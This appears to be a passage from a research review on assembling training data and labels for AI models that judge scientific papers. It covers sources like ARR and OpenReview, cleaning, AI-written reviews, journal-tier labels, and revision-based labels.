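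In March 2026 the project announced that, because of a communication error, it had released data on unaccepted papers from two 2024 rounds too early. Authors could ask for a retraction, but ARR-DC warns that withdrawing individual items after publication is infeasible.

Asking permission affects which papers end up in the data. ARR's earlier donations leaned towards papers with high scores, and *Review Arcade* (2026) warns that systems developed on ARR data may be too positive because the data includes few or no rejected papers. Some authors probably refuse after a rejection because ARR prints their names beside the donated draft and its reviews by default.

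The licence also restricts use. *ARR Data Collection Initiative 2025* (2025) rules out commercial purposes and says that nobody should use the data to pre-train language models, which is the first and largest stage of training. That seems to let a university fine-tune a judge model on the reviews, but not a company that plans to sell the model.

OpenReview's terms are looser. According to Staudinger and colleagues, it licensed its content under CC BY 4.0 in 2024, although the datasets built from it rarely mention this. The licence permits commercial use and has no clause about AI training, but it requires credit, which is awkward to give to an anonymous reviewer. Staudinger and colleagues also object on ethical grounds that reviewers may have had no way to opt out of publication. Those who wrote before about 2020 could hardly have expected their reviews to train an AI judge.

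Journals' contracts with software suppliers also affect how their private files can be used. Many journals handle submissions through ScholarOne. Silverchair's *ScholarOne Customer Terms* (2025) entitle the company to create and distribute "aggregate statistical and database compilations" derived from customers' content, including for commercial purposes, if these identify neither the customer nor individual users. A table of acceptance rates would clearly qualify, but it is much less clear that a model trained on confidential reviews would, since it might repeat a sentence from one of them.

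Some conferences already guard against training on unpublished papers. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, had two policies for reviewers in 2026. One banned language models. The other let reviewers give a submission to a model only if the provider did not train on what users entered and limited how long it kept the data.

### Preparing the data

The first task in cleaning is to find the manuscript that the reviewers read. On OpenReview, the public file of an accepted ICLR paper is the final version, which may already fix the faults that the reviews describe. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, assumes that the public file of a rejected paper is the version under review, but it may be a revision uploaded during the discussion. A model that compares accepted and rejected files is therefore comparing corrected papers with uncorrected ones.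 It may also be able to identify the accepted papers from the header alone, because the final version is marked as published at ICLR.

Lu measured the effect of the corrections using papers from EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference that uses ARR. Four language models scored the first draft and the final version with the authors' names removed. The two larger models scored the final version higher, at 3.78 against 3.66 and 3.88 against 3.81 on a five-point scale. These differences are small, but they are in the same direction as the label, so a model could exploit them during training.

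Recovering the originals is laborious. Alharbi searched the Internet Archive for copies of accepted ICLR 2026 papers from the review period and found 16. *Metag* (Sundar, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used preprints instead. It matched each accepted ICLR 2024 paper by title to an entry in an academic search engine, discarded matches whose titles differed by more than 5%, and downloaded the last version posted to arXiv on or before the submission date. This works only when authors post their papers early. After further filtering, the dataset covers 137 papers.

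Scores can also change during review. In Lu's data, 29.7% of reviews had a different overall score after the authors replied. Reviewers often raise a score without rewriting the review, so a dataset may pair serious objections with a favourable score. Lu asked four models to predict the score from the review, and a different model did best when the later scores were used instead of the original ones. Scores from different venues also need converting to a common scale, as SNOR does, although the same score may still mean different things at different conferences.

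The next step is to link resubmissions. The ward-lighting paper has three decisions, and a developer who counts it as three papers may train on one version and test on another. The model would then appear to judge a paper it has partly memorised. Matching exact titles is a good start. It linked about 80% of SNOR's papers to their public versions, but it fails when authors rename a paper. Comparing abstracts can catch many of the rest. All versions of a paper should then go in either the training data or the test data, not both.

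Developers also have to remove names and signs of the venue. Alharbi deleted author lists, acknowledgements and references, and cropped the page headers. Without the references, it is harder for a reader to see how far a paper differs from earlier work. The effect of names on scores seems to depend on the model. Alharbi found that invented affiliations made no difference to two models' scores, but three of the four models Lu tested gave higher scores once the names were removed.

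Finally, the training papers should be older than the test papers. With a random split, a model could train on a 2024 paper that praises a 2022 result and then seem to predict the 2022 paper's success. The test papers should also be newer than the underlying language model's training data, which may otherwise include the published paper and its reception. Alharbi chose ICLR 2026 because its submission deadline, in September 2025, came after both models' training data ended.

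### Reviews written with AI

The newest reviews are also the least certain to have been written by humans. Pangram Labs, which makes AI-text detection software, estimated that about 21% of the official reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI, according to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026). ICLR papers get about four reviews each, so if the AI-written ones were spread at random, about 61% of papers would have at least one (1 − 0.79⁴). *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) collects earlier estimates, which put the share of AI-generated text in reviews at major AI conferences between 6.5% and 16.9%.

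These figures leave out lighter uses of AI. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026), a study of reviews from ICLR and Nature Communications between 2022 and 2025, cautions that its method mainly finds reviews with little human editing and probably understates how many reviewers had help. Many reviewers may form their own opinion and use AI only to improve the wording. Their reviews are still good evidence of human judgement, but a detector may flag them anyway. Wei and colleagues warn that false alarms are especially common for non-native English speakers, so deleting every flagged review could remove a disproportionate share of their reviews.

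A review written entirely by AI does not show what researchers in the field value, even if it is good, and a developer who wants an AI model's opinion of a paper can get it directly. Alharbi's two models, neither of them recent, gave average scores of 7.0 to 7.2 to clear rejections, borderline papers and clear acceptances alike when they read only the text. Human reviewers had given the same groups 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8. Reviews like the models' would blur the difference between good and bad papers. But King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that newer AI reviews beat strong human ones on every measure they could construct, so these newer reviews may well improve editors' decisions.

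AI-written reviews also make reviewers look more consistent than they are. Two people who paste the same paper into the same model are likely to submit similar reviews, and a dataset would count these as two independent opinions. At most venues a human editor or area chair still makes the final decision, but only after reading the reviews, so the AI's preferences can affect the label even if a developer deletes the AI's text.

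Conference rules help only a little. ICLR 2026 required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model, and ICML's permissive policy forbade them to ask a language model about a paper's strengths and weaknesses, but both rules depend on reviewers' honesty. A developer can most easily remove AI reviews from the records of AAAI-26, an AI conference that added one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers.

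Humans wrote almost all reviews from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, so these reviews are safer for training. They work poorly for testing, because a current language model's training data probably includes the papers and later text showing which became famous. Papers too recent to be in that data come from the years with the most AI-written reviews. A developer could therefore train on the older records and, for testing, pay experts to judge a few hundred recent papers without AI.

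## Turning acceptances and rejections into labels

Once the papers are clean and linked, a developer has to decide what the model should predict about each one. The same editorial record can supply several labels, and each adds its own errors to the training data.

### Four possible labels

The simplest label is whether one venue accepted the paper. It comes from a real decision, but it treats all rejected papers as equally bad. If a conference accepts papers with average scores above about 6, a paper that scored 5.9 and one that scored 2 get the same label, although the first nearly got in. Labels from different years are also comparable only if the bar for acceptance stays the same.

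The mean reviewer score preserves the difference between a paper that scored 5.9 and one that scored 2. It assumes that a 6 from one reviewer means the same as a 6 from another, which is doubtful. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) attributes 26% of the variance in judges' rankings of published papers to the judge and only 18% to the paper. If the other 82% varied independently between judges, the paper would still account for only 47% of the variance in the average of four judges (18 / (18 + 82/4)). The share is probably higher for submissions, which differ more in quality than published papers. A developer could correct for harsh reviewers by comparing each score with that reviewer's average, but public reviews are usually anonymous.

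Pairing an accepted paper with a rejected one from the same venue and year controls for what they share, including the venue's standards and that year's competition. The ranking within such a pair is fairly reliable. At NeurIPS 2021, a second committee would have accepted 49.4% of the accepted papers and rejected 85.1% of the rejected ones. If it judged the two papers in a pair independently, it would accept only the originally accepted paper 42% of the time (0.494 × 0.851) and only the originally rejected one 7.5% of the time (0.506 × 0.149). In the remaining half of cases, it would accept both or reject both. So when a second committee accepts only one of the two papers, it chooses the same one as the first committee about 85% of the time.

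The number of pairs can overstate how much data there is. A conference that accepts 25 of 100 papers supplies 1,875 pairs but only 100 decisions, and a single wrongly accepted paper appears in 75 of the pairs. Requiring a large gap in reviewer scores makes the pairs more reliable but leaves few close cases to train on. Even so, where rejections are public, these pairs are probably the best of the four labels for training a model to rank papers.

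In most fields rejections are private, so the remaining option is to label papers by publication tier. Anyone can look up where a paper appeared, and its final journal partly reflects earlier decisions. The ward-lighting paper would get one low label for its third journal instead of three conflicting ones. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose journal rank because they had no access to rejected manuscripts and would otherwise have had to label every paper "accepted".

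Using journal tier assumes that a field agrees on how its journals rank and that better journals publish better papers. The second assumption is true only on average. Shen and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.4 between an article's quality and its journal's impact in medicine, so one accounts for about 16% of the variance in the other. In *Judges matter more than papers*, controlling for the journal cut the share of variance attributed to individual papers from 18% to 10%. Nearly half of the judges' agreement about papers was therefore associated with the journal, perhaps partly because its name impressed them.

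Experts' recommendations after publication are another possible label. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models could distinguish expert-recommended articles from other articles with more than 80% accuracy.

### Training on journal tiers

Gong and colleagues have tested publication tier as a label more thoroughly than anyone else. The first version of their study, *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, focused on management, and the latest covers eight social sciences.

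The team first sorted each field's journals into four tiers, called exceptional, strong, fair and limited. In management, team members who knew the field sorted 19 journals themselves. They put *Academy of Management Journal* and five others in the top tier, and *Journal of Managerial Psychology* and four others in the bottom one. In the other fields, experts nominated journals for each tier, and the team checked the nominations against citation metrics and recognised lists of good journals. The team then labelled each paper with its journal's tier.

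Next, a language model condensed each paper into a pitch of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the journal and the authors' names. Names are worth removing because models can make strong assumptions about prestigious researchers, as *Prestige over merit* (2025) found when it gave a model invented CVs. The model writing the pitches was also instructed not to improve a weak argument or add contributions the authors had not claimed.

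The pitches contain some information about methods and results, although Gong and colleagues describe them as free of both. The instructions call for the study's approach, and one sample pitch, about job applicants who list video gaming on their résumés, describes an experiment comparing gaming with volleyball at two levels of skill. The same pitch mentions "actual hiring biases", which reveals part of the finding. The trained models therefore judge something between a proposal and an abstract.

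For each field, the team fine-tuned three inexpensive models on 2,094 to 5,593 pitches labelled with their tiers. It tested them on 200 other pitches (120 in management) from articles published after June 2025. A quarter of the test pitches came from each tier, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Field | Training pitches | Best trained model | Best model without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
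| Psychology | 2,476 | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 5,593 | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 2,587 | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 2,094 | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 4,479 | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 2,931 | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 4,550 | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 2,251 | 55.0% | 30.0% |

In all 24 combinations of model and field, the model scored higher after training than before, by 35 percentage points on average. Because editorial decisions are noisy, even a perfect judge of ideas would score below 100%. The size of the training set does not explain the differences between fields, since psychology had fewer than half as many pitches as economics.

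In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who rated eight pitches each. Their majority vote matched the journal's tier for 41.6% of the 89 pitches without a tied vote. Eleven AI models from early 2026, prompted with written criteria for novelty and usefulness, averaged 31.1%. The best trained model scored 59.2% on all 120 pitches. A combination of two trained models scored 62.9% on the experts' 89, so the difference in pitches does not make the comparison unfair.

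The prompted models did badly largely because they set the boundaries between tiers in the wrong places. Six of the eleven never rated a pitch as limited, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier. When given two pitches, the prompted models usually picked the one from the better journal. GPT-5.2 was right for 78.7% of 300 pairs and GPT-4.1 for 76.0%, compared with 84.3% for a version of GPT-4.1 trained on tiers. For a laboratory that only wants to rank proposals, the training is therefore much less useful than the four-tier results suggest.

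### Confidence, shorter pitches and older papers

A trained model gives each tier a probability, which shows how confident it is. When Gong and colleagues kept only the tenth of the pitches on which each model was most confident, average accuracy rose to 94.6%. The models could therefore help sort papers even in fields where their overall accuracy is modest, with people handling the uncertain cases. But a tenth is only 20 pitches in most fields and 12 in management. A model with a true accuracy of 86% would get 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty, so the perfect scores in individual fields are weaker evidence than the average across all of them.

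Without such a filter, the top label is much less reliable. The best management model labelled 39 pitches exceptional, of which 24 were from top-tier journals. A quarter of the test pitches came from such journals. In a realistic pile of submissions that share would be smaller, so more of the pitches labelled exceptional would be mistakes.

The team also cut the management pitches to 40–60 words. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, while the larger GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. A developer who wants to score brief ideas from an AI research agent should therefore train on brief ideas or use a larger model.

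A model trained on papers from 2015–2020 scored 46.7% on the recent test, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent papers. It rated about 50% too many pitches as exceptional, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards. Some of the gap in scores may instead come from its smaller training set of 3,368 pitches.

Reinforcement learning with written reasoning did worse than fine-tuning, with 40.3% accuracy. Models wrote an argument before choosing a tier, and earned 1 point for the right tier or 0.3 for a neighbouring one, provided the argument supported the answer. Gong and colleagues suggest that this kind of judgement is hard to put into words. The scoring may also have lowered accuracy, because it rewarded cautious answers while the test counted only exact ones. A model with no idea of the tier earns 0.4 points on average by guessing one of the two middle tiers,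 but only 0.325 by guessing the top or bottom one.

Models trained on management papers did poorly in the other seven fields. GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9% there and the smaller models 32–33%, compared with 65.3% for the best models trained on each field's own papers. Either the fields have very different standards for good research, or the models mostly learn which topics go with which journals.

### Whether a lower tier means rejection

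Every paper in these datasets was published in a journal, so none is labelled as a rejection. The datasets treat a low journal tier as a substitute, assuming that better journals rejected the paper or would have. But in the survey of 10,580 manuscripts, most papers appeared in the first journal their authors tried. Many low labels must therefore reflect the authors' own opinion of where their paper belonged, which may be well informed, rather than an editor's decision.

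Li (2026), in *Merit or networks?*, provides a partial test. Li, who also co-wrote the eight-field study, used that study's economics models to score 6,208 National Bureau of Economic Research working papers issued in 2010–2015 on a scale from 1 to 4, then looked up where each paper had appeared.

| Where the paper appeared | Papers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five leading journals | 836 | 3.36 |
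| Leading specialist journal | 1,622 | 3.08 |
| Mid-tier journal | 1,006 | 2.85 |
| Lower-tier journal | 804 | 2.69 |
| No listed journal found | 1,940 | 2.85 |

The papers in the last row scored about the same as mid-tier papers, but they should have scored lowest if the tiers continued downwards into rejection. They are not all rejections, since some probably appeared in unlisted journals and others may never have gone to a journal. The Bureau's authors are also an elite group, so few of these papers are likely to be truly bad. Still, the result doesn't support reading "limited" as "rejected".

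Li's analysis also suggests why the ladder breaks down at the bottom. Li measured each paper's execution, meaning the quality of its writing, methods and checks, and its authors' professional connections, such as links to editors. Execution accounted for 61.5% of the explained variation in whether a paper reached any listed journal, but only 15.6% in whether it reached the top five. The share for connections rose from 15.3% to 38.8%. A pitch shows little about execution, so a model given only pitches is poorly placed to learn why papers reach no listed journal. It is better suited to spotting ideas that top journals favour than to screening out bad research.

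Some papers carry the top-tier label for reasons that a model cannot find in the pitch. Among papers whose ideas the trained models rated "fair", 1.9% of those by authors with no measured connections reached the five leading journals, compared with 14.1% of those by highly connected authors. Editors may know something good about the connected authors' papers that the pitch leaves out, or they may favour people they know.

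### What the experts were asked to do

Editors in the management test had a different task from their usual one. An editor normally has the whole manuscript and decides whether it is good enough for one familiar journal. Here each editor saw a short pitch and answered the question "how would you rate the quality of this research idea?" on a four-level scale whose definitions referred to journal tiers. The team marked the answer as right if it matched the tier of the journal that had published the paper. The median editor spent under two minutes on each pitch. The editors had no worked examples to learn from, whereas the models had trained on 4,479.

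More raters would probably not have closed the gap. Gong and colleagues also recruited 174 junior researchers, whose majority vote was right 40.8% of the time with about 21 ratings per pitch and 36.1% with about three, the size of the editors' panels. If random disagreement were the main problem, seven times as many ratings should have helped more. The raters may have shared a different idea of quality from the journals, or the pitches may have left out what the journals had responded to.

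None of the study's controls distinguishes between these explanations. The trained models beat the editors by 17.6 points at predicting journal tiers from pitches, which is a narrower skill than judging research. The comparison would be fairer if the editors were given the same pairs as the models, or saw a set of labelled examples first.

### Quality or subject matter

Journals also differ in the topics and types of article they publish. In psychology, the field with the highest accuracy, the bottom tier includes *Ecopsychology*, *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality* and *Journal of Reproductive and Infant Psychology*. Two of the four top-tier journals, *Psychological Bulletin* and *Annual Review of Psychology*, mostly publish reviews of earlier research. A model could do well by labelling pitches about religion as limited and pitches for literature reviews as exceptional, without learning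 which ideas are good.

Economics shows a similar pattern. The best model was right 97% of the time when it rated a pitch fair and 91% when it rated one limited. These tiers contain many specialised journals, such as *Journal of Economic History*, *Agricultural Economics* and *Post-Soviet Affairs*. The model was right only 64% of the time when it rated a pitch exceptional and 48% when it rated one strong, and the journals in those tiers overlap much more in subject. These mistakes could arise because the model relied on topics or because the top two tiers are closest in quality.

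Surface cues could explain the results reported by Gong and colleagues. The team argues that they cannot, because untrained models could have used the same cues but scored close to chance. However, an untrained model cannot know that the team put *Ecopsychology* in the bottom tier, so the topic becomes a useful cue only after training. Agreement among the trained models does not rule out surface cues either, because they all learned from the same labels.

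Some of the other controls are more informative. Removing the names of journals and authors rules out the most direct shortcuts. Shortening the pitches reduces the role of style, at least for GPT-4.1, but doesn't change their topics. Gong and colleagues also flagged journals that fit their field badly, including two tourism journals in sociology's bottom tier. They mention checks that exclude these journals but don't report the results.

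*A Graph Approach to the Academic Publishing Network* (2026) shows how much such a confound can matter. It used measures based on citations and output to try to identify journals that indexing services had removed from their lists. The removed journals had been fairly prominent. Against a comparison group that contained many obscure journals, the measures scored about 0.77 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Against journals of similar size that were still listed, they scored 0.46 to 0.48.

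Li's results suggest that the trained economics models learned something besides subject. Higher-scoring papers reached better journals even after Li controlled for their field within economics. When Li compared papers by the same author, which often share a subject, about two-thirds of the link between score and placement remained. Within a journal tier, higher-scoring papers also received slightly more citations.

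A direct test would keep whole journals out of training. Gong and colleagues used separate articles for training and testing, but drew both from the same journals. They could train a management model without any papers from *Organization Science* or *Journal of Managerial Psychology* and see whether it ranks papers from *Organization Science* higher. Comparing only papers on the same topic would make the test stricter. Matching papers by topic would also improve the training data, since the model couldn't use topic to tell a top journal's paper about sleep from a bottom journal's.

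### Follow-up studies

No independent group appears to have repeated the fine-tuning. The closest outside evidence comes from Shen and colleagues, who asked five open models to guess the journal quartile of 200 papers on organ transplantation. The models had no special training, and the best reached 35% accuracy, where chance would again give 25%. In a pilot test, the best set-up came within one quartile for 78% of papers, but always answering "second quartile" would score about 75%. These results support the finding that prompted models are bad at guessing tiers, but they don't show whether training would help.

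*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), also by Li, applies the trained economics models to AI-written papers. It attributes about 71% of the gap between AI and human papers to the quality of ideas and the rest to execution. If the models partly score subject matter, some of that 71% could reflect the topics AI systems choose rather than the quality of their ideas.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* that pooled publication outcomes describe the preferences of a whole field, and that an individual researcher may have good reasons to prefer something else. Better controls would not remove this objection.

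## Turning revisions and replies into labels

A "rejected" label applies to a whole paper and doesn't include the reason. Revisions are more specific, because authors usually change particular passages in response to particular comments. Two versions of one paper also share their topic, their authors and most of their text, whereas papers from different journals often differ in subject as well as quality. A model trained to tell the two versions apart therefore has little to learn from except the changes.

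### Three labels from one change

The basic record contains a passage from the draft, a reviewer's comment on it, the authors' reply and the revised passage. Suppose the draft of the ward-lighting paper reads, "Patients on dimmed wards went home twenty minutes sooner, which would save hospitals money." A reviewer objects that the paper has no data on costs. The authors reply that they have removed the claim, and the revised sentence ends at "sooner".

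One label a developer can get from this record is a preference pair in which the revised sentence is preferred to the draft. Another is whether the authors acted on the comment or refused it, and here they acted on it. This second label describes the comment rather than the paper, so a developer could use it to train a model to recognise useful criticism.

The remaining label is the size of the change. A common measure is the smallest number of words added, deleted or replaced to turn the draft into the revision, divided by the number of words in the longer version. The authors deleted five of 14 words, so the score is 0.36. Size is a poor guide to importance. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse a finding while hardly changing the score, and a copy-editor can change half the words in a paragraph without affecting its meaning.

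In the invented history, the journal rejected the paper even after this revision. The three labels don't depend on that decision, so a rejected paper can still supply examples of improvement.

### Matching comments to changes

Authors rarely mark which change answers which comment, so someone has to match them. *ARIES* (D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues, 2023) collects 6,501 computer science papers from OpenReview, with versions from before and after review. Its test set contains 196 comments that called for some change, each linked by hand to the paragraphs edited in response.

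The authors dealt with 78% of these comments. Of all the comments, 43% led to changes in the text, and 7% led to changes that the software could not read, such as a new figure. The authors answered the other 28% only in their reply. A developer who compares the two versions without reading the replies would therefore mistake many answered comments for ignored ones.

Matching by hand took about half an hour per review, so the team also built a training set automatically. Authors often quote a comment in their reply and then describe the change in nearly the same words they put in the paper. A program that looked for this overlap produced matches for 3,892 comments, and 46 of the 50 matches the team checked were correct. But the program found only 2% of the true matches for the hand-labelled comments, presumably because it misses most changes that authors describe loosely or not at all.

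A match shows that the authors changed something, but the change may not have solved the problem. *AUTOSUPERVISION* (Li, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell the difference, using papers and review files from Nature Communications. The model reads a comment, the authors' reply and the revised paper, but not the earlier draft. It then has to decide whether the authors resolved the concern fully, partly or not at all, and point to the evidence. The test has 8,790 cases from 557 papers. GPT-5.5 wrote the reference answers using later rounds of review, in which reviewers sometimes confirm that they are satisfied or repeat their objection. The tested models did not see those rounds.

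Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on checking revisions, with 0.501 out of 1. The score combines judging whether the concern was resolved, judging how far the paper changed, and finding the evidence, so it is not the share of revisions the model judged correctly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.455 on checking revisions but 0.754 on describing what a comment was about, which is evidently much easier.

Li and colleagues also withheld parts of the record from GPT-5.5. Its checking score was 0.04 with the comment alone, 0.24 with the comment and the reply, and 0.39 with the comment and the revised paper. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a model cannot tell how much a paper changed without seeing it. But authors may also exaggerate their changes in a reply, so a developer who labels comments as resolved should check the revised paper too.

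Fine-tuning on 500 papers raised the checking score of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 0.376 to 0.490, which is higher than GPT-5.5's score, so labelling revisions on a large scale could be cheap. However, another AI model wrote the reference answers, so some of the improvement may come from learning that model's tendencies.

### Learning which comments are useful

*RbtAct* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used authors' replies to rank reviewers' comments. It matched 75,542 comments on ICLR 2024 papers to the replies that answered them. GPT-5 then sorted the replies into five groups: the authors had made a specific revision, promised a specific one, promised something vague, defended the paper without changing it, or deflected the comment. These labels agreed with human labels 89% of the time.

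A comment that led to more change became the preferred item in a pair with one that led to less. Both comments always concerned the same aspect of the same paper, such as its experiments or its writing. The team made 21,822 pairs this way and used them to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, to write comments. The training method, direct preference optimisation, does without a separate reward model. Each comment's score is based on how much more likely the model is to write it now than at the start of this stage of training:

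score = β × log(probability now / probability at the start)

Here β is a constant that the developer chooses. These scores replace a reward model's scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, and training adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences more probable. Human raters gave the resulting comments 3.46 out of 5 for how readily authors could act on them, the highest rating of any system tested, including much larger models.

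Authors are more likely to act on comments that are easy to address. They can add a missing error bar in an afternoon, but they may be unable to fix a badly chosen control group. Comparing comments on the same aspect of a paper only partly solves this problem. Among comments about novelty, a request to cite an earlier study would usually rank above the remark that the study had already found the same thing, because a citation is easy to add, even though the remark is the more serious criticism.

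*ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used authors' replies to work out what a reviewer could usefully have asked for. Suppose a reviewer of the ward-lighting paper writes only that the link with sleep is speculative, and the authors respond by analysing how long patients slept. GPT-5.4 would then write a diagnosis (the paper does not show that patients slept longer) and a suggestion (compare hours of sleep between the two groups of wards). The model in training learns to produce both from the paper, without seeing the reply. The team built about 40,000 examples from 15,819 papers, and human checkers judged 84.8% of a sample of 500 acceptable.

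The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on these examples and then used reinforcement learning, with a separate scoring checklist for each criticism. Human judges preferred the trained model's suggestions over those of GPT-5.1 in 56.8% of comparisons overall, but in only 51.3% for technical accuracy, counting ties as half. The training seems to have made the advice more usable without making it more expert, which is still a good result for a small model. In 50 difficult cases where the authors' own fix was incomplete, the model extended or rejected that fix 66% of the time, so it did not simply learn to copy authors.

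The test set includes only comments whose replies contained a concrete revision. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes fundamental disputes about novelty, deep conceptual disagreements and irreparable flaws. Editors often reject papers for these reasons, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that a model can recognise them.

### Predicting a longer review

The amount of revision can also serve as a label for a whole paper. *FirstPass* (Singh, Luitel and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,668 review dialogues for papers that Nature Communications published between 2023 and 2025, split about evenly among biology, chemistry, neuroscience, physics and earth science. Each record holds the paper's main sections, the reviews from each round and the authors' replies. Because 97.7% of the records lack the text of the editor's decision letter, *FirstPass* uses the number of review rounds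 as the label, with two rounds counted as "standard" and three or more as "extended".

The team fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on three tasks. One copy learned to write first-round reviews, and second-round reviews that take account of the authors' replies. Another learned to answer either "standard" or "extended" after reading the paper and dialogue.

The second copy's success depended on which tokens counted towards the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. By default, the loss can include errors in predicting every token, even those in the input. The typical input here was nearly 10,000 tokens long, so the one-word answer made up about a ten-thousandth of the tokens, and the model mostly learned to predict the text of papers and reviews. The team fixed this by computing the loss on the response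 alone, which it calls response-only loss masking.

| Method | Correct on 318 test papers |
|---|---|
| Always answering "standard" | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with loss on the whole text | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, no special training | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no special training | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with loss on the response only (FirstPass) | 80.5% |

The important comparison is between the last two rows. FirstPass was right about 34 papers that the untrained model got wrong, and wrong about 23 that the untrained model got right. A difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.185). Changing the loss stopped training from making the model's predictions worse, but there is little evidence that training improved them much.

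The task may also be easier than it sounds. If the dialogue includes a third round of reviews, the model can find the answer by counting rounds. Even if the dialogue stops after the second round, a reviewer who is still unhappy will usually have said so. Singh and colleagues mention that phrases such as "major revision required" could reveal the answer, and suggest testing the model on manuscripts alone. That test matters because they want to use the model to warn authors of trouble before they submit, when there is no dialogue to read.

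The number of review rounds is a rough label, since a fussy reviewer or the habits of a field can add one. But the main limitation is that the dataset contains only accepted papers. Doubts about significance, for example, appear only where authors overcame them, so a model could easily learn that such doubts rarely lead to rejection.

*FIRSTPASS* (2026), the same team's companion paper on the dataset, explains that the dataset leaves out the papers' discussions and conclusions so that models form their own judgement instead of echoing the authors'. This is sensible for judging methods, but it also removes the sections where authors usually argue that their results matter.

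### When the later version is not the better one

Authors revise partly because they want to get published. If a reviewer asks for a pointless experiment, running it may be quicker than arguing. The paper gets longer without getting better, but the revision would still be labelled as better in a preference pair of the two versions.

The ward-lighting paper was right to drop its claim about money, because it had no evidence for the claim. Suppose the authors had good cost data and dropped the claim only because the reviewer disliked it. The labels would be the same: the authors acted on the comment, and the revised sentence is better than the draft. The record shows that the authors complied with the reviewer, which is easy to mistake for improving the paper.

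D'Arcy and colleagues scored edits for compliance from 1, for an edit that argues against the comment, to 3, for one that does exactly what the reviewer asked. In one example of a 1, a reviewer questioned the amount of training data, and the authors added only that their split was standard. Human authors' edits scored 3 in 68% of cases, compared with 94% for GPT-4's edits for the same comments. The human figure overstates how often authors comply, because it leaves out comments that they rejected in their reply without editing the paper.

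Training a model to treat every request as correct would make it even more compliant. Wang, An and colleagues (2026) designed a revision system, PaperJury, that can reject an invalid comment and record that the paper needs no fix. Training data could use a similar label for comments that authors were right to refuse, but someone would have to decide which comments those were.

Hedging raises the same problem. Reviewers often ask authors to tone down a claim, but adding "may" is right only if the evidence is weak. A model trained on many such revisions could learn to prefer cautious sentences whatever the evidence. Current AI reviewers appear to have the opposite bias. When *Style over Substance?* (2026) added hedges to confidently worded versions of papers, three AI reviewers all gave lower scores. Training on revisions might correct or overcorrect this bias, but either way the model would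 not learn to check whether the evidence justifies the hedge.

A developer could avoid authors' compromises by having an AI write the revisions. In *XtraGPT*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) drew up 20 criteria for good writing, such as a clear motivation in the introduction. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite passages from 7,000 ICLR 2024 submissions to meet the criteria, which produced 140,000 training examples. They then trained a seven-billion-weight model on these examples. After adjusting for length, an AI judge preferred the trained model's rewrites to the original model's about 59% of the time. But no author had chosen the revisions in the training data. When three doctoral students rated a sample on whether they would adopt the new text, the average was only 3.04 out of 5.

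Chen and colleagues also had an AI reviewer score 54 papers before and after their model revised them. On a four-point scale, presentation rose from 3.08 to 3.46, as one would expect from better writing. But contribution also rose, from 2.92 to 3.15, and soundness from 3.00 to 3.19, although nobody had run a new experiment. Clearer writing may have helped the reviewer identify strengths it had missed. It is at least as likely that the reviewer raised its scores because of confident presentation, in which case a judge model trained on such pairs would learn to do the same.

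AI revisions can also make a paper less accurate. In a preliminary test, *Paper Pilot* (2026) gave two models hedged paragraphs, along with the data behind them, and asked for something "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". All 45 revisions departed from the evidence, for example by removing hedges or adding unsupported claims. The paragraphs were artificial and the request encouraged exaggeration, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. But if the later version were always labelled as better, all 45 revisions would count as improvements.

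As a partial check, a developer could keep only the revisions after which a reviewer raised the score. Most of the score changes Lu found at EMNLP 2025 were half a point, and about two-thirds of those crossed a boundary that could affect the decision. But a harsh reviewer may raise a score to move closer to the other reviewers, whatever the authors wrote. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) found in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* that the strongest predictors of a change were the reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' ratings.

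The discussion also seems to affect decisions. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and Heo (2025) studied more than 28,000 ICLR submissions and found that acceptance was more likely when authors and reviewers had a prompt and substantive exchange. This could be because good replies win reviewers over, or because researchers with strong papers have better answers to give. A more direct check would be to ask researchers which of two versions of a paper is better, without telling them which came later. A few hundred such comparisons could show which kinds of revision usually help.

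### Rigour, presentation and significance

Two versions of a paper nearly always report the same discovery. Data on sleep can make the ward-lighting result more convincing, but no revision can increase the effect from twenty minutes to a day. Because the versions share a topic and usually have similar significance, comparing them mainly shows differences in rigour and presentation. Some revisions do change a paper's significance, for example by adding an experiment that shows an effect to be much more general than first thought, but most are more modest.

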